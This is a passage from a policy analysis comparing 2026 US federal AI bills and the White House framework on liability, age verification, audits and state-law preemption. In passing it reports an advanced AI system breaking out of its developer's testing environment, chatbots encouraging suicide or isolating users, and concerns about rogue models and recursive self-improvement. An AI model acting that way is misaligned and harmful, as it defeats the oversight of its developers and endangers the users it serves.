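| Inadequate warning | The developer did not take reasonable care to give proper instructions or warnings |
| Broken promise | The system did not live up to an express warranty |
| Defective product | The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when sold or distributed, even if the developer took every possible care |

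In each case the person must also prove that the failure or defect was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning that the connection was close enough for the law to hold the developer responsible.

The draft defines harm broadly. Harm includes injury, death, damage to other property, financial loss, reputational damage, emotional distress and a "distortion of a person's behavior that would be highly offensive to a reasonable person". That last category might cover a chatbot that persuaded a lonely user to cut off their family.

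The US Attorney General, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals could sue in federal court. Companies might not be able to, because section 731 doesn't list them among those who may sue, even though the draft's definition of a claimant includes companies and its section headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer". A shop could therefore have trouble bringing a case if an AI agent deleted its records.

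**Proving a bad design.** Someone who claims that a design was careless must usually show that the developer could have chosen a reasonable alternative. If a man kills himself after a chatbot encourages him to, his family could argue that a filter to end such conversations would have reduced the risk, and that the chatbot was not reasonably safe without one. They would not have to show an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The court could also infer a defect from the incident if such incidents ordinarily result from defects, which would help families who cannot find out what went wrong inside the model.

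The draft does not make clear whether people suing on the defective-product ground would also have to show an alternative design. It ties that requirement to careless design, so a person might avoid it by suing on the defective-product ground, which also doesn't require proof of carelessness. But the requirement applies to claims that a system is "unreasonably dangerous", and the defective-product ground uses those words. If the requirement doesn't apply to that ground, few people would sue over careless design.

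**Misuse by other people.** A developer could be liable for a system that is unreasonably dangerous when someone misuses it in a foreseeable way. If a criminal used a model to make a poison, the victim could sue the model's developer. The White House, by contrast, wants to stop states from penalizing developers for a third party's unlawful conduct.

The law firm Alston & Bird lists developer liability among the main differences between the Blackburn draft and the White House framework. Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026) point out in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the framework warns against open-ended liability. Liability under Title VII of the draft can fairly be called open-ended, because the title doesn't cap damages and would give people four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause.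 For a child, the four years would not start before age 18, so someone harmed at nine could still sue at 21.

Title VII would also give developers a reason to take the Energy Department's tests seriously. If the department had warned a company that its model could help a poisoner, the company would struggle to convince a court that a later poisoning was unforeseeable. The company could still release a model after a bad test result, but lawsuits could make the release very expensive. This incentive would be weaker if the government classified the test report, because victims might be unable to use it as evidence.

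**Businesses that use AI.** A business using another company's AI system would normally be liable only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. But it might also be held liable in place of a developer that was bankrupt or outside the court's jurisdiction. For example, a clinic could owe a patient damages for harm caused by a bankrupt startup's AI system. Latham & Watkins advises developers and deployers to review their insurance and supplier contracts. To make foreign developers easier to sue, the draft would require them to appoint a US agent to receive legal papers before offering AI products in the country.

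Calli Schroder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told Duball that the draft "enshrines industry interests". That claim is hard to reconcile with the draft's Title VII, which would expose developers to many more lawsuits than they face now.

### Children's safety and age checks

Title V would affect AI companies more than any of the draft's other rules on children. Everyone who wanted to use a chatbot would need an account and would have to prove their age with a government ID or another reliable method. Typing in a date of birth would not be enough. When the title took effect, companies would have to freeze all existing accounts until the users had proved their age. The White House framework would accept a parent's confirmation of a child's age, which probably wouldn't satisfy Title V.

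Companies would have to prevent anyone under 18 from using AI companions, which are chatbots designed to encourage or facilitate simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. That definition would be hard to apply to a homework assistant with a warm manner. Chatbots would also have to tell all users that they don't provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services. Each violation of these rules could cost up to $100,000.

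Title V would also create two crimes, each with a fine of up to $100,000 per offense. A company would commit the first by offering a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it risked drawing minors into sexually explicit conduct. The second covers chatbots that encourage suicide, self-injury or imminent violence, and it protects adults as well as minors.

The age checks would probably face a constitutional challenge. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that made pornography sites verify their visitors' ages. Title V goes much further, because adults would have to prove their age even for ordinary tasks, such as getting help with a spreadsheet.

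Title IV would give online platforms a duty of care covering design features that foreseeably contribute to harms such as eating disorders, suicidal behavior and compulsive use. This duty would rarely apply to stand-alone chatbots. Users under 17 would get the most protective settings by default. Social platforms with more than 10 million monthly users in the United States would have to undergo a yearly outside audit and publish a report based on it.

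### Yearly audits for political bias

Title VIII would require an annual independent audit of each "high-risk" AI system for discrimination based on viewpoint or political affiliation. The audit would not cover discrimination by race or sex, even though the title is headed "Bias mitigation and equity". Providers would have 180 days to report the results to the FTC, but the draft doesn't require them to correct any bias the auditor finds.

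The FTC would decide which systems are high-risk, based on the danger their use poses to health, safety, rights or economic security. This is an odd way to choose systems for a political audit, because it might include software that detects faults in a power grid but leave out a chatbot that millions of people ask about elections. Large AI companies would also have to give all their staff yearly ethics training on high-risk systems, using a curriculum set by the FTC.

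### Section 230 and copyright

Two provisions outside AI safety could affect support for the draft as much as its safety rules. Title III would repeal Section 230, which would expose websites that host users' posts to new lawsuits, whether or not they use AI. Title XV would decide the main legal dispute over AI training in favor of copyright owners. Many developers argue that copying works to train a model is *fair use*, an exception that allows some copying without permission. Section 1501 would declare that unauthorized copying for AI training is not fair use. It would also presume that a model trained on another model's output contains the copyrighted works used to train the original, unless its developer could prove otherwise by clear and convincing evidence. Under Title XIII, a copyright owner could use a subpoena to find out whether a developer had trained on their work, and a court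 would presume copying if the developer didn't comply. The White House framework, by contrast, treats training on copyrighted material as lawful, according to Latham & Watkins, but acknowledges that others disagree and asks Congress to do nothing that would affect the courts' decision. It also suggests that Congress consider letting copyright owners bargain with AI companies as a group without breaking antitrust law, which could get some of them paid while the courts decide whether developers need their permission.

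### The safety duties compared

The table covers the June version of the Obernolte–Trahan draft, from the U.S. House of Representatives print, and not the later FRONTIER Act.

| | Obernolte–Trahan draft | Blackburn draft | White House framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with over $50 million in revenue; the heaviest duties start at $500 million | Developers of systems above 10^26 operations, whatever their revenue; chatbot companies; all AI developers for liability | AI services that minors are likely to use; no duties specific to frontier developers |
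| Duties before release | Publish a report by the day of release; large developers must also publish and follow a safety plan | Join the Energy Department program and hand over code, weights and data on request; take reasonable care in designing chatbots | Age checks and child-safety features; nothing specific to frontier models |
| Outside checks | Licensed private auditors every six months, for large developers | Energy Department testing with no pass mark; yearly private audits of high-risk systems for political bias | None required; security agencies would build expertise and consult developers |
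| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately | At least $1 million a day for refusing to take part in the program or deploying without complying; up to $100,000 per violation of the chatbot age rules | None specified |
| Liability for harm | No new right to sue developers over safety violations; state common-law claims continue | New federal right to sue over careless design, poor warnings, broken promises and defective products | Warns against open-ended liability; states could not penalize developers for other people's unlawful use; general laws still apply |

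## Who supported and who opposed each proposal?

The Obernolte–Trahan draft had three sponsors from each party, but labor unions, consumer advocates and AI safety groups opposed it, mainly because of its preemption clause. The Blackburn draft won many more endorsements, though no other senator is on the list from her office. Congress had enacted none of the three proposals by December 2026. By then Trahan had rewritten her frontier-safety bill to let states set stricter rules than the federal government's.

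### The sponsors of the Obernolte–Trahan draft

Republicans Obernolte, Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana released the draft with Democrats Trahan, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia and Scott Peters of California. Their statements in the June release from the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte suggest that the Republicans were more ready than the Democrats to pass it. Franklin said he looked forward to introducing the bill in the House. Houchin said that a patchwork of fifty state laws would make the country fall behind China, and that the draft still let states protect children. Subramanyam wanted to "get a bipartisan conversation started". Peters called the draft "an encouraging first step" and asked to hear from the people it would affect. He later said he had supported it so that the sponsors could develop a better bill, according to the July release from the Office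 of Congressman Jay Obernolte.

Trahan's decision to join mattered most, because Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would sign a bill preempting state AI laws. Bullock reports that Trahan said she was motivated by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, two months before the draft came out, and Bullock describes months of intense negotiation. Mythos therefore probably settled her decision but didn't start the talks. In her June statement, Trahan stressed threats to national security, safety and jobs, and didn't mention preemption.

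Obernolte and Trahan both made large concessions. Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium, accepted mandatory audits and incident reports. Trahan had wanted more oversight of AI but agreed that states would lose their power over model development for three years. Bullock calls this a compromise in the truest sense, "which means that everyone hates it". He adds that neither sponsor appeared to have the backing of their party's leaders.

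### Opposition to the June draft

Tech Times reported that the House Democrats' Commission on AI rejected the draft within hours of its release. Bullock quotes the commission's complaint that the bill "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and asks which bill does. He writes that earlier federal AI bills were mostly inoffensive, and that some would only have started a discussion about creating a voluntary program. This is a good reply to someone who wants a federal law above all, but a Democrat could reasonably prefer the state laws already in force to a federal law that fell short.

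Two union presidents, Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers and Sara Nelson of the Association of Flight Attendants, gave the draft a "hard no". In a joint statement quoted by the Washington Examiner, they called it a giveaway to the AI industry at workers' expense. According to Roll Call, the draft's workforce title would fund AI education, set up a research hub on AI's effects on workers, and collect better data, including on AI's role in layoffs. None of these provisions would limit how employers use AI, but the draft would leave states free to set such limits. The unions' claim that it blocks responsible state laws is therefore only partly right.

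ARI began campaigning against the draft before the final text was public. In the week of the draft's release, ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. ARI's president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, called preemption a "generational mistake". He argued that state lawmakers had protected families from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled.

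Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, said the draft traded away child-safety, civil-rights and consumer laws "for nothing in return". That misdescribes the draft, which would subject developers to federal audits, reports and fines, and would keep general civil-rights and consumer-protection laws. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen made a better objection, that without enough federal staff to enforce the rules, "it's just words on paper". Congress would have to fund CAISI in separate spending bills, and the preempted state laws would stop applying even if it didn't.

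The technology industry disliked a different part of the draft. NetChoice, a trade group, supported the effort in general and liked its education and workforce provisions. But its policy director, Patrick Hedger, objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" and to data-sharing duties that he thought could expose trade secrets. Stronger audits might have won over some safety groups but would have lost the sponsors support in the industry, so they had little room to negotiate.

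Republicans could object to the draft for preempting state laws at all or for preempting too few of them. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter" the week after the draft's release. His position would also rule out the White House framework. A Republican who wanted one national rulebook could complain that the draft preempted only state rules on AI development, so a company selling AI products would still face different rules in each state.

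State officials continued to make AI policy. On 9 June, five days after the draft came out, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced that a law on AI in advertising had taken effect and said "we are setting the rules of the road". The draft would not have affected that law, because the law concerns how advertisers use AI.

### Are federal audits worth three years without state laws on development?

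The best case for the trade is that states would give up audits that may never work in exchange for federal audits that could. Of the three states with frontier laws, only Illinois requires audits. Those audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few such standards exist because the field is so new, and the Illinois law doesn't explicitly let any agency write them. Bullock argues that even at its best, Illinois has only a small fraction of the federal government's capacity to run a technical program for companies in other states. New York's financial regulator can write some rules under the RAISE Act, but Bullock doubts that it could regulate California software companies as rigorously as the Commerce Department could, for both practical and constitutional reasons.

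Bullock expects that without a federal law, the executive branch and the intelligence agencies would handle dangerous models one at a time, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5. A state can't take over this work because it has no control over export rules or classified testing. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who supports the July version of the bill, thinks federal evaluation by third parties would quickly build expertise outside "exec branch scrambles" and show how AI companies use their own models internally. Someone who expects very dangerous models within a year or two would make large concessions to start such a program now.

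Opponents reply that the audits wouldn't help many of the people who would lose state protection. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The June draft nearly passes that test on catastrophic risk. It would replace three state laws with federal duties that are mostly as strong, and add licensed audits that California and New York don't require. The main losses would be the regular reports on internal use and protection during the months before the federal duties began.

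The draft fails the test on other subjects, such as Texas's ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material or Colorado's bias checks on hiring models, because auditing whether a model helps with biological weapons does not protect children or job applicants.

A supporter could answer that these losses are small, because states could still regulate the sale and use of such systems, and temporary, because preemption would end after three years. Bullock replies that the losses still matter politically, because some of the state laws at risk have powerful supporters, especially child-safety laws aimed at developers. Bullock argues that the sponsors made opponents of people who might otherwise have had no objection to frontier audits, because the bill threatened those laws and had no child-safety provisions of its own.

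The larger loss would be state laws that had not yet passed, such as those California proposed in November. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the proposals included emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI labs. Had the June draft been law, a court would very probably have treated monitoring a model's training as regulation of development and blocked it. California might still have been able to shut down a model that was already on sale.

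Supporters of a single federal standard can fairly argue that a monitor placed in a lab by California would in effect supervise models for the whole country, even though people in other states have no vote there. But the June draft contained no comparable federal monitors and left it to the courts to stop a dangerous release, so the country would have lost the stricter state rule without getting a national version of it.

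Bullock makes the fullest case for the federal audits, but still judged the June draft "net-negative" and said Congress should not pass it as written. That seems right, because the draft paired the audits with preemption of state laws, including some that had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The sponsors could narrow the preemption clause without weakening the audits.

### The July bill

The same six sponsors did much of this in the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced on 23 July with Obernolte as sponsor and the other five as original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). They never introduced the June draft as a whole. The House Science Committee had already approved another piece of it on 25 June as a separate Obernolte bill to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security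 center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

The sponsors' tone had changed since June. Houchin, who had warned about state laws and China, now pointed to an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. She said such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Subramanyam called the situation a "four-alarm fire" and wanted a bill that could pass before the current Congress ends.

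Many critics of the June draft at least partly supported the new bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, collects their statements and says the sponsors had spent seven weeks using feedback to narrow preemption and sharpen the audit and reporting rules. Bullock called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he thought passing it would be "a pretty heavy lift". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, found it meaningfully better than the June draft. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation liked that it would concentrate on a handful of companies and leave the rest of the industry alone, a reason that would appeal to more Republicans. A sponsor's office selects friendly quotations, but several of these supporters also said the bill still had flaws.

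ARI was less satisfied. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, it pointed out that preemption would begin immediately, while the market for private auditors "will take years to set up". AVERI, which praised the bill, also asked the sponsors not to displace state laws until the federal replacements were ready. The sponsors could have met this objection by starting preemption when the first audits were due.

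ARI also noticed that the preemption clause no longer had a sunset. The July bill therefore preempted less state law, but did so permanently. California could add its own audit rules for catastrophic risk only if Congress changed the law. For supporters of state regulation, this made the trade worse on catastrophic risk, where the federal program was strongest, but the narrower preemption made it much better on everything else.

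ARI also objected that the bill would let developers decide whether to release a risky model by weighing its benefits against its dangers, even though they profit from the release. Carson credited the sponsors with including a mechanism that lets the government halt deployment, but thought Congress and the public should debate whether developers should make the first decision.

### Support for the Blackburn draft and for its parts

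On 22 April 2026, Blackburn's office listed 22 organizations and a former FBI agent as supporters of her draft, in *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026). Ten of the organizations represent copyright owners or creative workers, including the Motion Picture Association and the Recording Industry Association of America. Others campaign on child safety, family policy or AI safety. None of the 22 develops AI models, which isn't surprising, since the draft would make developers easier to sue and require them to get permission before training on copyrighted works.

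The supporters' statements often stop short of endorsing the whole draft. The Motion Picture Association said it appreciated Blackburn's commitment to copyright and innovation, and looked forward to working with her. The Copyright Alliance singled out the provisions on AI training. The AI Policy Network praised the Energy Department's evaluation program, and ParentsSOS, a group for families who have lost children to online harms, stressed the Kids Online Safety Act. Steinhauser called the provisions on model evaluation, accountability and the workforce a "strong starting point for bipartisan negotiation". These statements show that parts of the draft are popular with the groups that asked for them, but not that songwriters support the Energy Department's program or that safety groups want to repeal Section 230.

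The April announcement names no Senate co-sponsor for the draft, but several of its parts have supporters in both parties. Blackburn wrote the NO FAKES Act, on digital replicas, with Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat. She wrote the Kids Online Safety Act with Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and the Senate passed a version of it 91 to 3 in 2024. Supporters of these bills won't necessarily support the whole draft, however. A senator who wants stronger rights against voice cloning may not want to repeal Section 230, and few Democrats would be eager to vote for a bill named after Trump.

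In June, the White House also offered to support those two acts, rather than the whole package, in exchange for preemption.

Some of the same organizations took positions on more than one proposal:

| Organization | Blackburn draft | Obernolte–Trahan draft | FRONTIER Act of July |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARI | Endorsed | Opposed | Better, but needs critical changes |
| Alliance for Secure AI | Endorsed as a starting point | Opposed because of preemption | None found |
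| Encode | Praised | None found | A step in the right direction |
| Alliance for a Better Future | Endorsed | None found | A serious step forward |
| AVERI | None found | Had concerns | Strongest federal proposal to date |

ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI both endorsed Blackburn's draft in April and opposed Obernolte and Trahan's in June, although the June draft had the more detailed safety program for frontier models. Preemption is the most likely reason, because Blackburn's draft would have left the state safety laws in force. ARI may also have had other reasons, since Carson praised Blackburn's draft for addressing the urgent concerns of families and workers. The Alliance for a Better Future, by contrast, wants a national standard and thought Blackburn had handled preemption carefully.

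### The White House framework in Congress

Blackburn was one of the framework's public supporters in the Senate. In April she endorsed its call for Congress to create one national rulebook and urged both chambers to turn the framework into law. House Democrats took the opposite position with the GUARDRAILS Act, a bill to protect states' power to make AI laws. The bill directly contradicts the framework's seventh part, which left the two parties little to negotiate over.

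Republican leaders also faced opposition from their own side. The Washington Examiner noted that some activists on the right, as well as the left, wanted far-reaching state rules. Roy's opposition showed that this view had support in the House, where Republicans had passed the 2025 moratorium by a single vote. In the Senate, an ordinary bill usually needs sixty votes to overcome a filibuster, so preemption could not pass there without Democrats.

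By September, Republican leaders were discussing much stronger federal rules than the framework had recommended. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Reuters report on talks among John Thune, the Senate majority leader, Ted Cruz, chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Their draft would override state AI laws, require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court.

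This trade would have given Democrats a federal power to stop a model, which the Obernolte–Trahan draft from June lacked, and Republicans would have kept preemption. Whether it was fair depended on how much state law the bill would override, which was unclear because the negotiators had published no text. They also disagreed over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

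Cruz, who had championed the 2025 moratorium, wrote that he was working with Thune and Klobuchar on catastrophic biological and nuclear risks. But he had canceled a committee markup before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the senators still seemed far from a deal by early October.

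Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, also went beyond the framework. Hashim and Irwin report that he supported a "kill switch" for AI models that go rogue. Republican leaders kept the framework's goal of preemption much more than its opposition to regulating the models themselves.

### The House bill stalls

The FRONTIER Act had support in both parties but made slow progress. Subramanyam was pushing for a committee markup in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). On 16 September, Trahan and Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led members of both parties in asking House leaders to act on AI immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*). The next day, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena,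 2026) reported that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. The delay was therefore partly due to the House schedule, which the majority's leaders control, and not only to disagreement over preemption.

As the midterm elections approached, some Democrats had less reason to hurry. Hashim and Irwin describe a fear in the party that Republicans would force a bill through in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress. Possible bills included the Senate leaders' bill and the FRONTIER Act. Even Democrats who liked the audits might have preferred to wait for a Congress in which their party could ask for audits without preemption.

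In October, *Politico* published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. This is one journalist's reading, though he notes that AI safety advocates widely criticized the draft. His reading is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set by statute, although the company could sincerely want a clear process and still prefer one that makes blocking difficult.

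### Trahan's change of approach

Hashim and colleagues reported on 20 November that Trahan had released an updated FRONTIER Act that month. The update set a federal floor and removed the July bill's ceiling on a few catastrophic-risk subjects.

Criticism of the July bill probably explains part of it. With a floor, state laws would stay in force while the federal program took shape, so a slow start at the Commerce Department would no longer leave a gap. A floor would also remove the permanent ban that ARI had objected to.

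The midterms help explain the timing. Democrats won the elections of 3 November, which strengthened their position in the Congress that begins on 3 January 2027. In June, Trahan needed to offer preemption to get a Republican partner and a realistic chance of a vote. After the elections, she could expect a better deal if she waited. She still couldn't ignore Republicans, because Trump could veto a bill and a Senate minority could block one.

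Fear of rapid AI progress was another likely reason. The updated bill adds a category of catastrophic risk from *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI trains a more powerful successor without human help. Hashim and colleagues describe growing alarm that AI companies were close to this, after reports that AI had greatly accelerated development at Anthropic. Some people thought they could reach it by the following summer. Suspending state laws while a federal agency licenses its first auditors is harder to justify if the danger might arrive within months.

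The change removed what Obernolte had gained from the original compromise. He still sponsors H.R. 9925, the July bill, which his office presented as a uniform national standard to prevent a patchwork of state rules. A federal floor would allow that patchwork to continue. A Republican who had accepted audits only to get preemption would have little reason to support the updated bill, unless he now worried more about the risks than about the state laws.

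### Three new proposals in December

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Trahan's updated bill as one of three serious proposals on frontier AI in Congress by 4 December. None of the three would preempt stronger state laws, which the paper calls "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

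| Proposal | Authors | Main difference from the others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Updated FRONTIER Act | Rep. Trahan | The least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff (D-Calif.) | A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Reps. Beyer, Sara Jacobs (D-Calif.) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

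The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast models' capabilities grow, although most of its measures would not take effect for eighteen months. That delay would be much less harmful than the one in the Obernolte–Trahan draft, because California, New York and Illinois could enforce their own laws in the meantime. Maloy's support shows that at least one Republican would back strong federal rules without getting preemption in return, but it is unclear how many others would follow her.

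Blackburn's draft is not among the three. In April she urged Congress to turn the White House framework into law, but by September Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were leading the Senate's main negotiations. The bills she combined in her draft are more likely to pass separately, especially those on digital replicas and children's online safety, on which Democrats already work with her.

The White House's March framework proposed no audits, but the administration later asked for them without waiting for Congress, while state laws were still in force. In October it announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Hashim and colleagues report that by early December the force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

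This weakens the argument that states must give up their laws to get federal audits, but there is still a case for a statute, because a president can withdraw an executive program at any time. The June draft would have written the audits into law, and the MONITOR Act would do the same for the administration's case-by-case control of model releases.
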